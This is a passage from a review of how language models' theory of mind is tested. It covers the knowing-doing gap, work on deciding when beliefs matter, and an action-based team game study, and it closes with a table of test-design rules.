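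One reply is that random play is the right strategy in game theory, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues answer that language models mostly deal with people, who aren't worst-case opponents. Another reply is that prediction is enough when a person will make the decision. Riemer and colleagues accept this for some uses, but argue that people also use such scores to decide whether a system is ready to act on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the problem the "knowing-doing gap" and considers this critique more serious than complaints about leaked test data.

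The experiments support the claim that a good prediction score doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of a deficit in theory of mind. Even when Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B exactly what its partner would do next, its regret was 0.238 per round, almost three times that of the simple program. A lack of information about the partner doesn't explain this regret, because a player who knows the next move will be rock only has to choose paper. Riemer and colleagues point to difficulty in reasoning over a long record of past rounds, which is the kind of extra demand that Hu and colleagues want researchers to control for.

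### Deciding when to consider minds

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that the usual tests skip the step that comes before working out what someone believes, which is deciding whether beliefs matter at all and how many layers of them to consider. A wrong answer can come from ignoring beliefs when they matter or from reasoning badly about them, and a right answer shows little if the problem didn't require considering beliefs.

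When a question asks "where does Anne think Sally will look?", the model doesn't have to decide whether to consider the characters' minds. To check this, Wagner and colleagues asked models how many layers of belief the questions in Hi-ToM and FANToM required. GPT-4o identified the number almost perfectly, although it answered many of the questions incorrectly. They conclude that these benchmarks test logical inference but not the decision to consider minds.

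The check provides some evidence, but a model could get the number right by counting words like "thinks". The check also prompts the model to consider beliefs, which it may not do when given only the question. GPT-4o did much better on ToMi when a prompt told it to consider what a character knows, which suggests that even explicit questions about belief don't always lead a model to do this.

### A test without a question about belief

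*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) goes further by making the model a player that has to act. Two teams of two are in a room where people come and go and move objects between containers. At the end, the model is told which player must name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell someone what is in the container, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking reduces the score by half a point.

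Suppose that the model's teammate will answer, and $p$ is the probability that the teammate is wrong about the container. If the model knows the contents and the teammate will trust it, telling changes the team's expected score by

$$p \times 1 - 0.5$$

so it pays only if the teammate is more likely wrong than right. Nobody asks the model what the teammate believes, but it needs to work that out to choose well.

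Ackerman tested 28 language models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the four tasks. Some newer ones matched the ten human participants at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at recognising what it didn't know itself, for example when its character had left the room and others could have changed the contents. Story questions can't test this, because the reader learns about every event. With written reasoning, the best models scored almost perfectly on all four tasks.

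Ackerman then retested some of the more successful models without written reasoning. They chose the right action 64.3% of the time when they had to distinguish a teammate's true beliefs from false ones. This rose to 97.4% when a list of what each player knew replaced the story, so the rules of the game weren't the main obstacle. When asked directly what a mistaken teammate believed, models were right 99.7% of the time. They could often state a belief that they failed to use, which fits Wagner and colleagues' idea of a separate step.

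However, the 99.7% covers only false beliefs, so a model that always named the first object in the container would also do well. The typical error in the game was informing a teammate who already had a true belief, and the score doesn't show whether models could recognise those cases.

A more persuasive result is that extra changes in what the players knew lowered the accuracy of models without written reasoning, while extra irrelevant events had little consistent effect. This suggests that these models were following the players' knowledge.

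Ackerman calls the work preliminary. It uses one game and covers only knowledge, belief and ignorance. The human participants came from online groups interested in AI alignment. Once the scenarios are public, companies can train models on them.

### Rules for designing a test

| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Ask about reality and the past in the same story | Crediting a model that has lost track of the object |
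| Pair each false-belief story with a true-belief one | Crediting a habit of naming the old place |
| Ask about every character | Crediting a rule that ignores names |
| Try to solve the test without information about the characters | Mistaking a shortcut for reasoning about beliefs |
| Keep some story structures out of training | Mistaking a learned template for a general ability |
| State what each character can see | Marking a reasonable answer wrong |
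| Check the answer key with a separate program and with people | Penalising correct reasoning |
| Vary length and distractors separately from belief | Blaming belief for a memory problem |
| Add a matching story about an outdated sign or photograph | Calling a general difficulty a problem with minds |
| Test people on the same items | Comparing models with an imaginary perfect human |
| Use new items and models with fixed weights | Mistaking training on the test for progress |
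| Require an action as well as an answer | Assuming that a model uses the beliefs it can state |
| Include cases where beliefs don't matter | Missing a failure to judge when to consider minds |
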